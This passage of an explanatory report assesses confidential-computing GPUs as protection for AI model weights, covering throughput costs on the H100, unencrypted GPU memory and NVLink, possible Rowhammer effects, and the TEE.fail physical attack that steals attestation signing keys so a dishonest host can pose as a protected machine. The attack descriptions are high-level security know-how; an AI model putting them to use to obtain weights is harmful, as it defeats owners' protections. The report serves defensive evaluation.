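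After loading, the weights stay on the GPU and the slowdown is small. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found that a well-configured server lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, while standard software could lose 30 to 40%. They assumed the security guarantee holds, so their paper is evidence only about speed.

Servers that often swap models lose more throughput in confidential mode. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) tested this on one H100, the generation before the B200, and found 45 to 70% higher throughput without confidential mode, which means that turning it on cut throughput by roughly 31 to 41%. The paper attributes this mainly to encryption and decryption while loading models.

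*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 also leaves its own memory and the NVLink connections between GPUs unencrypted. When a model spans several H100s, traffic between the GPUs therefore has to go through the host to stay secure. The next generation encrypts both. The host's software can't read the H100's memory in confidential mode, so an attacker would probably need physical access to the inside of the GPU package to read it.

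Rowhammer might also work against GPUs in confidential mode. Lin and colleagues list their attack's effect there as unknown and note that the memory feature it relies on is still available. They also cite research showing that metadata from the message queues between CPU and GPU leaks information in confidential mode, though metadata alone would not give an attacker the weights.

Physical attacks are a more serious weakness. TEE.fail, an attack academic researchers published in October 2025, uses a probe on a server's DDR5 memory to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including the keys that sign attestation records. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its kernel, and a dishonest hosting company has both. With a stolen signing key, the attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and an owner who trusts the attestation record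 would send that machine the key to the weights. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope for their technologies, so owners still have to consider who can open the server.
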